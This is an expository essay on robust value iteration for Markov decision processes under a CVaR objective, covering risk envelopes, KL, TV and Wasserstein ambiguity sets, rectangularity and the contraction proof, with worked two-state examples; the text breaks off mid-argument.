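# Robust Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with a CVaR Objective, and How Its Fixed Point Responds to Model Error

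## Markov decision processes, CVaR and the two kinds of uncertainty

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers took up such models around 1950, often to manage inventories, and they now underlie reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. Value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, starts with any guess of what each situation is worth and repeatedly improves it by looking one step ahead, until the values settle.

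Standard value iteration maximises an average. A policy with a good average can still lead to rare disasters, and the average itself can be wrong if the probabilities used to compute it come from limited data. Replacing the average over next states with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes, addresses the first problem. It is harder to say how much this helps with the second.

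### The model and its solution

An MDP has finitely many states and actions. In state s the decision-maker picks an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities make up the transition kernel P. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1.

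A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. Its value function is the expected total discounted reward from each starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

With rewards in [0, 1], every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this upper limit the effective horizon, since it is proportional to the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its weight. Restricting rewards to [0, 1] loses no generality here, because rescaling all rewards by a positive factor or shifting them by a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Rewards here depend only on s and a, so the next state is the only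 source of randomness. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state too. In an ordinary MDP, that dependence can be averaged out beforehand, but in a robust MDP it generally cannot, because the average changes with the kernel.

The Bellman operator T takes a guess V of the state values and returns a better one:

The Bellman optimality operator T maps a value function V to (TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }, where the sum is over next states s′.

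The expression in braces is the expected return from taking action a once and then stopping with a final reward of V(s′). T leaves exactly one value function unchanged. This fixed point, V⋆, gives the best achievable value from every starting state. Choosing an action in each state that attains the maximum when V = V⋆ gives an optimal policy. This policy is stationary and deterministic, and no policy that remembers the whole history can beat it. Under some risk-averse objectives, history-dependent policies can do better than any stationary one.

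Value iteration computes V⋆ by setting V_{t+1} = TV_t. T is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two guesses shrinks the largest gap between them in any state to at most γ times its previous size. After t rounds the error is therefore at most γ^t times the initial error. From this, Chen and colleagues derive that reaching an accuracy of ε takes no more than about 1/(1 − γ) × log(initial error / ε) rounds, however many states there are.

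The planner cannot observe the error in its guess, only how much the last round changed the guess. Grand-Clément gives a stopping rule based on this change. If applying T changes the guess by at most ε(1 − γ), the guess is within ε of V⋆, and the policy that treats it as correct loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this bound is 18ε, so a small error in the values can cause a noticeably larger loss for the policy.

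### A two-state example

A small example has two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9. In A there are two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 0.8 and stays in A. "Risky" gives a reward of 1, then moves to B with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in A. B gives a reward of 0 and returns to A. The tail fraction, τ = 0.2, matters only once the planner becomes risk-averse.

Always playing safe earns 0.8 for ever, worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 in A. For always playing risky, note first that B is one unpaid step away from A, so V(B) = 0.9 V(A). Then

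V(A) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(A) + 0.1 × 0.9 V(A)] = 1 + 0.891 V(A),

which gives V(A) = 1/0.109 ≈ 9.17 and V(B) ≈ 8.26. A planner who cares only about the mean plays risky.

Value iteration converges to the optimal values from a guess of zero in every state. The first round compares only immediate rewards, 0.8 for safe and 1 for risky, and gives V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0. In the second round safe is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 and risky 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 1.81, so V(A) = 1.81 and V(B) = 0.9. The third gives V(A) ≈ 2.55 and V(B) ≈ 1.63. The error is then 6.63, close to the guaranteed upper bound of 0.9³ × 9.17 ≈ 6.69. That bound takes 65 rounds to fall below 0.01, but the policy is optimal from the first round on.

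At the fixed point, choosing safe once and risky at every later step is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 9.17 ≈ 9.05, only 0.12 less than the 9.17 from always choosing risky. The difference reaches 1.17 only when this loss recurs at every step.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let Z be a random reward, so low outcomes are bad. Its value-at-risk at level τ, VaR_τ(Z), is the τ-quantile, the smallest z with P(Z ≤ z) ≥ τ. CVaR_τ(Z) is the average of the worst τ fraction of outcomes. It equals the mean at τ = 1 and approaches the worst outcome as τ shrinks towards 0.

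Both measures come from finance. In *Expected Shortfall* (their name for CVaR), Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as a portfolio's minimum loss in the worst cases and CVaR as its expected loss in those cases. A trader can therefore make the losses beyond the quantile arbitrarily large without changing VaR.

"The average of the worst τ fraction" is clear enough when Z varies continuously, but it needs a formula that also works for lumpy distributions. The usual one is

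CVaR_τ(Z) = sup over c of { c − E[(c − Z)₊] / τ },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved it (for losses) on the assumption that the distribution has no jumps, and their sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete ones. The expression in braces is a concave function of the cutoff c. Between jumps its slope is 1 − P(Z < c)/τ, so it climbs while less than τ of the probability lies below c and falls once more than τ does. It peaks at the τ-quantile, and the height of the peak is CVaR. One maximisation thus yields both numbers.

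Suppose Z is 0 with probability 0.1, 5 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.6, and take τ = 0.2. The chance of Z ≤ 0 is only 0.1, and the chance of Z ≤ 5 is 0.4, so VaR is 5. To fill the worst fifth, take all of the outcome 0 (probability 0.1) and then 0.1 of the 0.3 that sits on the outcome 5:

CVaR = (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.2 = 2.5.

The formula gives the same value. At c = 5 it gives 5 − (0.1 × 5)/0.2 = 2.5; at c = 0 it gives 0; at c = 10 it gives 10 − (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 5)/0.2 = −2.5. The mean, for comparison, is 7.5.

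The lump of probability on 5 is an atom at the quantile, and the calculation had to split it. Averaging all outcomes at or below 5 gives 3.75, which is too high because it covers the worst 40% of cases instead of the worst 20%, while averaging only those strictly below 5 gives 0, which is too low because it covers the worst 10%. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) corrects for this by taking the probability-weighted sum of outcomes up to the quantile, subtracting the excess probability times the quantile, and dividing by τ. Here that gives (1.5 − 0.2 × 5)/0.2 = 2.5 again. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) describes the same step as averaging a fractional number of scenarios. Splitting an atom is the normal case in a finite MDP, because the value of the next state can take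 only finitely many values.

Splitting the atom also makes CVaR continuous in τ. In the example, VaR jumps from 0 to 5 as τ passes 0.1, while CVaR rises from 0 at τ = 0.1 to 3.75 at τ = 0.4, following 5 × (1 − 0.1/τ).

VaR has a worse defect, which is that it can penalise diversification. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together. If each bond has a 0.15 chance of losing 10 and τ is still 0.2, each bond alone has a VaR of 0, but the pair loses 10 with probability 0.3 and so has a VaR of −10. CVaR never penalises pooling in this way. In this example it is −7.5 for each bond and −10 for the pair, which is better than the −15 of the two taken separately.

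CVaR shares three more properties with the ordinary mean that matter for dynamic programming. Adding a constant to Z adds the same constant to its CVaR. Multiplying Z by a positive number multiplies its CVaR by that number. If one reward is at least as high as another in every case, its CVaR is at least as high too.

### Rewards, costs and other people's notation

Much of this literature minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. The bad tail is then the upper one, and every worst case is a maximum instead of a minimum. For example, a planner minimises the highest cost over a set of kernels instead of maximising the lowest reward. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses this convention and writes the CVaR of a cost Z as the minimum over w of w + E[(Z − w)₊]/α.

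For ordinary MDPs the choice is harmless, as Grand-Clément remarks, because E[Z] = −E[−Z]. For CVaR, flipping the sign also requires switching to the opposite tail. In the example above, the worst fifth of Z averages 2.5. The lowest fifth of −Z is −10 throughout, and flipping the sign back gives 10, the average of the best fifth of Z.

The level is a second trap, since a "95% CVaR" in the finance papers is τ = 0.05 here.

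| Source | Z is a | Bad tail | Level in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | upper | β = 1 − τ |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | loss | upper | α = 1 − τ |
| Chow and colleagues | cost | upper | α = τ |
| Acerbi and Tasche | profit | lower | α = τ, with the sign of the result reversed |

Chow and colleagues also make a slip in defining VaR. They correctly describe it in words as the 1 − α quantile of the cost, but their formula has α where 1 − α belongs.

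### Chance and ignorance

Even a planner who knows the kernel exactly can still be uncertain about the outcome. In the two-state example, always playing safe yields a total of exactly 8. Always playing risky yields 9.17 on average, but a single run can total anywhere from about 5.26, if every visit to A ends in a trip to B, to 10, if none does. This uncertainty about the outcome is often called aleatoric, and more data will not reduce it.

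The other kind of uncertainty, often called epistemic, is ignorance of the kernel itself. Planners rarely know P, so they estimate a kernel P̂ from the frequencies of observed transitions. As Chen and colleagues describe it, model-based reinforcement learning then typically plans as if P̂ were accurate. If the planner tries risky ten times in A, there is a 0.9¹⁰ chance, about 35%, that it never leads to B. The estimated probability of reaching B is then zero, and risky looks like a guaranteed 1 per step. Collecting more data corrects this, but has drawbacks.

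Chow and colleagues match the two problems with two lines of work. Risk-sensitive MDPs replace the expected total reward with a risk measure such as CVaR. Robust MDPs still maximise the expected total reward, but under the worst kernel in a set of plausible ones. In Grand-Clément's example, the set contains every kernel whose entries lie within some ε of those of P̂, with a smaller ε where there are more observations.

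There are good reasons to guard against either kind of uncertainty. The mean describes a long series of runs, but a patient or a firm close to bankruptcy may get only one. A policy's value also depends on the kernel's entries in a complicated way, and Grand-Clément warns that a policy which does well under P̂ may not do well under kernels close to it. Planning makes this worse, because maximisation favours actions whose value the estimate happens to overstate. However, switching from risky to safe in the example gives up 1.17 of the average reward of 9.17, or 13%, and the planner gains nothing in return if the kernel is right and the problem will be faced many times.

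The two protections are not independent either. Sarykalin and colleagues caution that CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data when the model's tails are wrong, because CVaR depends on the outcomes that VaR leaves out. Those outcomes also have the fewest observations. In the 35% of cases where the ten trials never reach B, the tail average computed from P̂ contains no bad outcome, however small τ is. Yet CVaR also equals the mean under the worst of a certain set of altered probabilities, which makes it look like a robust method already.

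## How a tail average becomes a worst case over transition probabilities

CVaR belongs to a large class of risk measures, defined by four conditions, that equal a worst-case mean over a set of altered probabilities. The proof of this equality also shows where the altered probabilities come from, which a single step is enough to show. In that step, the planner has already chosen an action, the nominal kernel gives each next state s′ a probability P(s′), and V(s′) is the value of arriving there.

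### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure ρ assigns one number to a random reward. It is coherent if, for all random rewards X and Y:

- X ≤ Y in every case implies ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) (monotonicity);
- ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every constant c (translation invariance);
- ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0 (positive homogeneity);
- ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) (superadditivity).

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, credit the idea to Artzner and colleagues (1999). Their conditions include subadditivity, which is superadditivity written for losses. Grand-Clément requires concavity instead, which is equivalent to superadditivity when positive homogeneity holds. The mean and CVaR meet all four conditions. VaR fails superadditivity, as the example of the two bonds showed, and the variance fails translation invariance because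 adding a constant does not change it.

The dual theorem states that, with finitely many outcomes, ρ is coherent exactly when there is a closed, convex, non-empty set 𝒬 of probability distributions with

ρ(V) = min over Q in 𝒬 of Q·V, where Q·V = Σ Q(s′) V(s′).

Grand-Clément calls 𝒬 the risk envelope. Papers on robustness often describe an adversary who picks Q from this set to hurt the planner.

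Any minimum of Q·V over a set of transition probabilities Q is coherent. Raising V in some states cannot lower Q·V, because probabilities are never negative. Adding a constant c to V adds c to Q·V, because probabilities sum to 1, and multiplying V by a positive factor multiplies every Q·V by the same factor. The minimum is superadditive because the adversary must use a single Q for X + Y but may choose a different Q for each when X and Y are evaluated separately.

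The proof of the converse constructs the set from ρ. Superadditivity and homogeneity make ρ a concave function of the vector V, so at any point V₀ there is a plane that touches ρ and lies on or above it everywhere. By homogeneity, this plane passes through the origin, so its height at V is Q·V for some vector of slopes Q. Monotonicity makes the slopes non-negative and translation invariance makes them sum to 1, so Q is a probability distribution. The envelope is the set of slope vectors Q of all these planes.

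### CVaR as a limit on the density ratio

For CVaR the envelope has a simple form. It contains every distribution that raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/τ:

CVaR_τ(V) = min { Q·V : 0 ≤ Q(s′) ≤ P(s′)/τ for every s′, and Σ Q(s′) = 1 }.

The derivation starts from the formula CVaR_τ(V) = sup over c of { c − E[(c − V)₊]/τ }. Take any cutoff c and any Q in the set. Since Q sums to 1,

Q·V = c − Σ Q(s′)(c − V(s′)) ≥ c − Σ Q(s′)(c − V(s′))₊ ≥ c − Σ P(s′)(c − V(s′))₊ / τ.

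Replacing c − V by its positive part cannot decrease the sum being subtracted, and neither can then replacing Q by its upper limit P/τ. So the mean of V under every Q in the set is at least the CVaR.

Some Q also attains the bound. Let c be the τ-quantile of V. This Q gives each next state worth less than c its full allowance P(s′)/τ, gives those worth more than c nothing, and splits the remaining probability among those worth exactly c. The remainder fits within their allowances because states worth less than c have total nominal probability less than τ, and states worth at most c have total nominal probability at least τ. With this Q, both inequalities become equalities.

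The limit can also be interpreted without an adversary. For τ < 1, Q satisfies it exactly when P = τQ + (1 − τ)R for some distribution R. So Q is the distribution of the next state within some slice of the cases with total probability τ, and the minimum is the lowest average over any such slice. Deng and colleagues express the set through the density ratio ξ = Q/P, which must lie between 0 and 1/τ and average 1 under P.

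### Finding the worst case by sorting

A planner does not need a general optimisation program to find the minimum:

1. Sort the next states from the lowest V(s′) to the highest.
2. Go through them in that order and set Q(s′) = P(s′)/τ for as long as the total stays at or below 1.
3. Give the next state in line the probability that remains, and all later ones zero.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that this greedy rule is optimal and identify the minimisation as a continuous knapsack problem, in which a packer may take fractions of items. In the earlier example with outcomes 0, 5 and 10, the allowances at τ = 0.2 are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The rule gives 0.5 to the outcome 0, and step 3 splits the atom at the quantile by giving the remaining 0.5 to the outcome 5. The mean is 2.5, as before.

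Sorting S values takes on the order of S log S operations. When rewards depend only on s and a, the list of next-state values is the same for every state and action, so the planner can sort once per round of value iteration. Filling then takes at most S steps for each state and action, or S²A steps in all with A actions. Computing the ordinary averages takes the same order of work, so replacing the mean with CVaR adds little computation.

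In the two-state example at τ = 0.2, the worst case for the risky action can assign a probability of up to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to B and up to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to A. B is worth less, so its probability rises from 0.1 to the maximum of 0.5, and A gets the remaining 0.5.

With the risk-neutral planner's values, V(A) ≈ 9.17 and V(B) ≈ 8.26, this lowers the average next value from 9.08 to 8.72. One step of look-ahead then gives risky a value of about 8.84. Safe stays at about 9.06 because it has only one possible next state, so the adversary has no probability to shift. A planner who uses CVaR for this step therefore plays safe. With these values of A and B, the two actions tie at τ ≈ 0.41, where the altered probability of B is about 0.24. Once τ falls to 0.1, B's allowance is 1 and the CVaR equals V(B), so lowering τ further has no effect.

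### The set moves with the kernel

The limits are multiples of P, so the whole set depends on the kernel the planner supplies. Suppose the planner has estimated the probability of B as 0.05 when it is really 0.1. The limit for B then drops from 0.5 to 0.25. This error overstates the mean next value by about 0.046 and the CVaR by about 0.23, five times as much. In general, the error can grow by a factor of up to 1/τ.

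However, the set does cover some errors in the estimate. A set built on an estimate P̂ contains the true P if P(s′) ≤ P̂(s′)/τ for every next state s′, that is, if no estimated probability is below τ times the true one. In the example, any estimate for B between 0.02 and 0.82 satisfies this. The CVaR under P̂ is then a lower bound on the true mean, but not on the true CVaR, as the estimate of 0.05 showed.

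If ten trials of risky reach B at least once, the estimate is at least 0.1 and the set contains the true kernel (leaving aside the tiny chance of nine or ten trips to B). In the 35% of cases where they never reach B, the estimate is zero and CVaR gives no protection at any level τ, because 0/τ is still zero. Widening the set may not help either. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) combines CVaR with a second ambiguity set, but in the density-ratio version, a next state with nominal probability zero still has probability zero.

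Whether this is a defect depends on why the probability is zero. If the transition is impossible, the adversary should not be able to use it, and keeping its probability at zero avoids needless caution. If the transition is possible but absent from a small sample, the set excludes the error the planner should guard against.

### Other sets and the risk measures they induce

Any fixed set of distributions around P defines a coherent risk measure, so a planner can also start from a set and derive the risk measure from it.

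The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(s′) log(Q(s′)/P(s′)), measures how far Q departs from P. The worst mean over all Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ log(1/τ) is the entropic value-at-risk at level τ:

EVaR_τ(V) = sup over θ > 0 of { −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θV)] − (1/θ) log(1/τ) }.

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same τ. If Q/P never exceeds 1/τ, then the average of log(Q/P) cannot exceed log(1/τ), so the KL ball contains the whole CVaR set. At τ = 0.2, the KL adversary can raise the probability of B in the example from 0.1 to about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for CVaR. The CVaR adversary cuts the probabilities of the best next states to zero, while the KL adversary typically multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to exp(−θV(s′)), which shrinks those of the good states without removing them. Neither can put probability on a next state with nominal probability zero, since the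 KL divergence would be infinite. KL is one of the φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the density ratio, and *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) extends the construction of EVaR to that family.

A ball in total variation distance (TV) limits how much probability the adversary may move in total. For a radius r, the best strategy is to take probability r away from the best next states and put it all on the worst state. What was left in place is the worst 1 − r fraction of the nominal distribution, which has mean CVaR_{1−r}(V), so the worst case is

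r × min V + (1 − r) × CVaR_{1−r}(V).

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves this formula for losses, and *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) uses it in control. The minimum is over all states, including those with nominal probability zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* also covers a ball restricted to distributions on the nominal support. The minimum is then only over next states that P can reach, so the worst case can be less severe.

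A Wasserstein ball requires the planner to specify a distance between every pair of states. The distance between Q and P is then the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. The adversary can move probability to any state, but moving it farther uses more of the ball's radius. It therefore prefers moves that lose the most value per unit of distance, and may shift probability to a moderately bad state nearby rather than a much worse one far away. Computing the worst case takes a small linear program for each state and action instead of a sort.

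With only two next states, the Wasserstein worst case is exactly a CVaR. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, prove this for a good state and a catastrophe that lie a distance D apart. Let p > 0 be the nominal probability of the catastrophe and ε the radius. The adversary can move at most ε/D of probability, so p rises to p + ε/D, provided this is below 1. CVaR raises p to p/τ. The two agree when

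τ = p / (p + ε/D).

For the risky action, p = 0.1 and ε/D = 0.4 give τ = 0.2. This match holds only for that kernel, because the Wasserstein adversary adds a fixed amount to the probability while the CVaR adversary multiplies it by a fixed factor. Ganguly and Křetínský add that with three or more states the worst case is no longer an ordinary CVaR, because it also depends on the distances between states.

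The table sets the size of each ball so that the probability of B rises from 0.1 to 0.5, then keeps that size and changes the nominal probability. A and B are one unit apart.

| Limit on Q | Risk measure | Size | B if P(B) = 0.1 | B if P(B) = 0.05 | B if P(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio ≤ 1/τ | CVaR at level τ | τ = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| KL divergence ≤ r | EVaR at level exp(−r) | r = 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
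| TV distance ≤ r | mixture of CVaR and the worst state | r = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Wasserstein distance ≤ ε | a CVaR if there are two outcomes | ε = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

Halving the estimate halves the probability that the CVaR adversary assigns to B and barely changes the probabilities that the TV and Wasserstein adversaries assign. Planning against those two therefore protects better against a rare event that the data understate, but sacrifices more return when the event is impossible.

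Ganguly and Křetínský give a starker case, a five-state "cliff" whose catastrophic state has nominal probability zero. The nominal value is 57.5. With a radius of 0.25 for every ball, the worst-case value is −345 for Wasserstein, −217.5 for TV and −3.4 for KL. They conclude that only the Wasserstein ball reaches the catastrophe, but by their own numbers the TV adversary also moves 0.25 of the probability there. The Wasserstein adversary moves more, 0.40, only because the distances between states happen to be short. Measuring those distances in smaller units would reverse the order, so equal radii do not make different balls comparable.

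Gotoh and colleagues show that the balls also differ in how fast the worst case moves away from the mean as they start to grow. In terms of rewards, a small TV ball of radius r lowers the worst case below the mean by r times the gap between the best and worst next values, and a small KL ball lowers it by √(2r) times the standard deviation. A Wasserstein ball lowers it by its radius times the steepest loss of value per unit of distance. For CVaR with τ just below 1, the drop is (1/τ − 1) times the gap between the best next value and the mean. The worst next value affects this drop only through the mean, because a mild CVaR does little more than trim the best outcomes. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that a decision can be robust by one of these measures and fragile by another.

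A lower limit on the density ratio makes the worst case less severe. If Q/P must also be at least L, the adversary has to leave a share L of the nominal distribution unchanged, and the worst case becomes L times the mean plus 1 − L times a CVaR. Planners who maximise a weighted average of the mean and CVaR are therefore solving a worst-case problem. With L = 0.5 and CVaR₀.₂, the altered probability of B is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3.

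### A price in place of a limit

All the sets so far have a hard edge: the adversary may use any Q inside for nothing, and no Q outside at any price. Dropping positive homogeneity, while keeping monotonicity, translation invariance and concavity, removes the edge. Grand-Clément calls the resulting risk measures concave. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, treat risk as something to keep low and so call them convex. Their dual form is

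ρ(V) = min over all distributions Q of { Q·V + α(Q) },

where α(Q) is a penalty that the adversary pays for choosing Q. In the proof of the dual theorem, homogeneity forced the touching plane through the origin. Without it the plane can miss the origin, and α(Q) is the height at which it crosses. A hard set is the special case in which α is 0 inside the set and infinite outside.

The standard example is the entropic risk measure, ERM_β(V) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βV)], with penalty α(Q) = KL(Q, P)/β. To see why, let Q* be the distribution proportional to P(s′) exp(−βV(s′)). Substituting the definitions gives, for any Q,

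Q·V + KL(Q, P)/β = ERM_β(V) + KL(Q, Q*)/β.

The last term is never negative and is zero only at Q = Q*, so the adversary chooses Q* and the minimum is ERM_β(V). *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that ERM_β(V) approaches the mean as β approaches 0 and the worst outcome as β grows without limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* connects the same penalty with risk-sensitive control, where an imagined adversary disturbs the noise in a system and incurs a KL divergence penalty for doing so.

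With β ≈ 2.4, the adversary raises the probability of B to 0.5 for the risky action, as it does under CVaR₀.₂. The value is about 8.93, compared with 8.72 under CVaR₀.₂, because the adversary's penalty of 0.21 is added to the value.

If the planner doubles all rewards, V doubles too. The CVaR adversary still assigns B a probability of 0.5, but the entropic adversary raises it to 0.9 because the harm from B is now larger relative to the penalty for changing the probabilities. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) accordingly classes the entropic measure as concave but not coherent, and EVaR as coherent. The planner has to choose β with the units of reward in mind, which is a drawback when the scale of the rewards is arbitrary.

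A limit on KL divergence and a penalty on it are closely related. The formula for EVaR contains ERM_θ and optimizes over θ to find the penalty, 1/θ per unit of KL divergence, at which the adversary would stop at log(1/τ) even without a limit. EVaR is homogeneous, unlike ERM with a fixed θ, because this penalty adjusts when the rewards are rescaled.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the penalised form when nobody can say exactly which kernels are plausible. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the penalty α(Q) grows, because the dual form implies Q·V ≥ ρ(V) − α(Q) for every Q. If B's true probability were 0.7, the kernel would lie outside the CVaR set, and the CVaR of 8.72 would overstate the true average next value of 8.53. The entropic measure would still give a lower bound of 8.93 − 0.43 = 8.50. With a KL penalty, however, the guarantee is empty for any kernel that can reach a state with nominal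 probability zero, because the penalty for such a kernel is infinite.

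## The robust Bellman operator and why it is a contraction

An infinite-horizon MDP never ends, so a risk-averse planner has to take a worst case at every step, including the steps already folded into the values of the next states. The operator for this replaces the average in the ordinary Bellman operator with a minimum. Let 𝒬(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the adversary may use after action a in state s. Then

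(TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over Q in 𝒬(s, a) of Q·V }.

For CVaR at level τ, the set 𝒬(s, a) contains every distribution Q with Q(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/τ for all s′. The inner minimum is the CVaR of V(s′), which the planner computes by sorting the next states by value. At τ = 1 the set contains only P, and T is the ordinary Bellman operator. Most of what follows holds for any closed, non-empty sets that stay fixed while V changes, so it also covers KL, TV and Wasserstein balls. If the reward depends on the next state, the adversary minimises Q·(r + γV) instead, and the same arguments apply.

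### Rectangularity

The operator minimises separately for each state and action. This gives the right answer only if the adversary can choose each row of the kernel independently of the others. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, call a set of kernels with this property (s, a)-rectangular. The CVaR set is (s, a)-rectangular because its limits on each row depend only on the same row of P.

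A planner's uncertainty is often not rectangular, because one unknown parameter can affect several transition rows. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a state s₀ leads either to a good state G, with reward 1, or to a bad state B, with reward 0, and both lead straight back to s₀. Action a₁ reaches G with probability p, and action a₂ reaches it with probability 1 − p. Suppose the planner knows nothing about p. An adversary who chooses the two rows separately can send both actions to B, which gives s₀ a value of 0, but no single p does that. If the planner picks between the actions with a fair coin, it reaches G half the time whatever p is, and the value of s₀ is about 2.37 at γ = 0.9. The operator T gives too low a value here because it minimises over kernels that the planner has already ruled out.

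The rows linked in this example belong to different actions in the same state. Ho and colleagues study sets of this kind, which they call s-rectangular. In each state, the adversary has one budget for changing the transition probabilities and must divide it among the actions. Dynamic programming still works with a modified operator, and some stationary policy is optimal, but that policy may have to randomise, as in the coin toss. For several common sets, their method for computing the operator is slower than for an ordinary MDP by only a logarithmic factor.

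Links between different states cause more serious problems. Suppose a path passes through one state that gives a reward of 1 with probability p and later through another that gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p. Without discounting, the expected total is 1 for every p, but minimising separately at each state sets p to 0 at the first and 1 at the second, which gives a total of 0. Finding the true worst case requires knowing how often the policy visits each state, which a single step of look-ahead does not provide. Grand-Clément also notes that the return need not be convex in the kernel, because it involves products of transition probabilities from successive steps. Ho and colleagues report from earlier work that for general sets it is NP-hard to find the worst case even for one fixed policy, and that every optimal policy may have to randomise and depend on the past. They also cite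 a 2024 proof that the two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow dynamic programming for arbitrary rewards.

A planner with linked uncertainty can still enlarge the set until it is rectangular and apply T. The result is a lower bound on the worst-case mean, but it may be very pessimistic.

### Two proofs of the contraction

Let U and V be two guesses, and let d be the largest gap |U(s) − V(s)| over all states. Then TU and TV differ by at most γd in every state.

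1. *The minimum changes by at most d.* Let Q_V be the worst distribution for V at (s, a). The adversary could also use it against U, so min Q·U ≤ Q_V·U = Q_V·V + Q_V·(U − V) ≤ min Q·V + d. The last step holds because Q_V·(U − V) is an average of numbers that never exceed d. Exchanging U and V gives the same bound in the other direction.
2. *Discounting shrinks the change.* The reward r(s, a) is the same for both guesses, so the value of each action changes by at most γd.
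3. *The maximum over actions does not enlarge it.* Let a be the best action under U. Then (TU)(s) = r(s, a) + γ min Q·U ≤ r(s, a) + γ min Q·V + γd ≤ (TV)(s) + γd. Exchanging U and V completes the proof.

The proof holds even if the worst distributions for U and V differ. It requires only that each distribution also be available when evaluating the other value function, which is why the uncertainty sets must not depend on V. The contraction factor is γ at every level of τ, so the guaranteed convergence rate is the same for a very cautious planner as for a risk-neutral one.

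A shorter proof, which Grand-Clément uses for ordinary MDPs, relies on two properties of T. It is monotone, meaning that raising V anywhere never lowers TV, and adding a constant c to V adds exactly γc to TV, because each Q sums to 1. Since U ≤ V + d in every state, TU ≤ T(V + d) = TV + γd. The same holds with U and V exchanged, so TU and TV differ by at most γd in every state.

With bounded rewards, this version requires only that the risk measure be monotone and translation invariant. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) calls a risk measure with these two properties monetary. An operator built on VaR or on the entropic risk measure is therefore also a γ-contraction, even though VaR is not a worst-case mean over any set. Coherence also lets us interpret the fixed point as a worst case over a hard set of kernels.

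Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that T has exactly one fixed point V⋆ and that the iterates V_{t+1} = TV_t converge to it. Each change V_{t+1} − V_t is at most γ times the size of the one before, so the sizes of the changes have a finite sum and the iterates approach a limit that T leaves unchanged. There cannot be two such limits, because T would have to shrink the distance between them while leaving both in place. As in the risk-neutral case, ‖V_t − V⋆‖ ≤ γ^t ‖V_0 − V⋆‖, where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry.

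### The fixed point as an iterated CVaR

To say what V⋆ measures, take a policy π and apply CVaR afresh at every step:

V^π = r₀ + γ CVaR[ r₁ + γ CVaR[ r₂ + … ] ],

where each CVaR looks one step ahead from the state reached so far. This is the iterated CVaR. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, gives a small calculation with travel times, where long times are bad. With probability 0.9 traffic is normal and the trip takes 10 minutes. With probability 0.1 it is busy and the trip takes anything from 20 to 80 minutes, uniformly. At τ = 0.5, the worst half averages 10 if traffic is normal and 65 if it is busy. Seen from the day before, the worst half of those two numbers consists of the busy case, with weight 0.2, and the normal case, with weight 0.8, which gives 21. Applying CVaR once to the whole distribution of travel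 times gives 18, so the two objectives differ.

V⋆ is the highest iterated CVaR that any policy can achieve. The argument has two halves:

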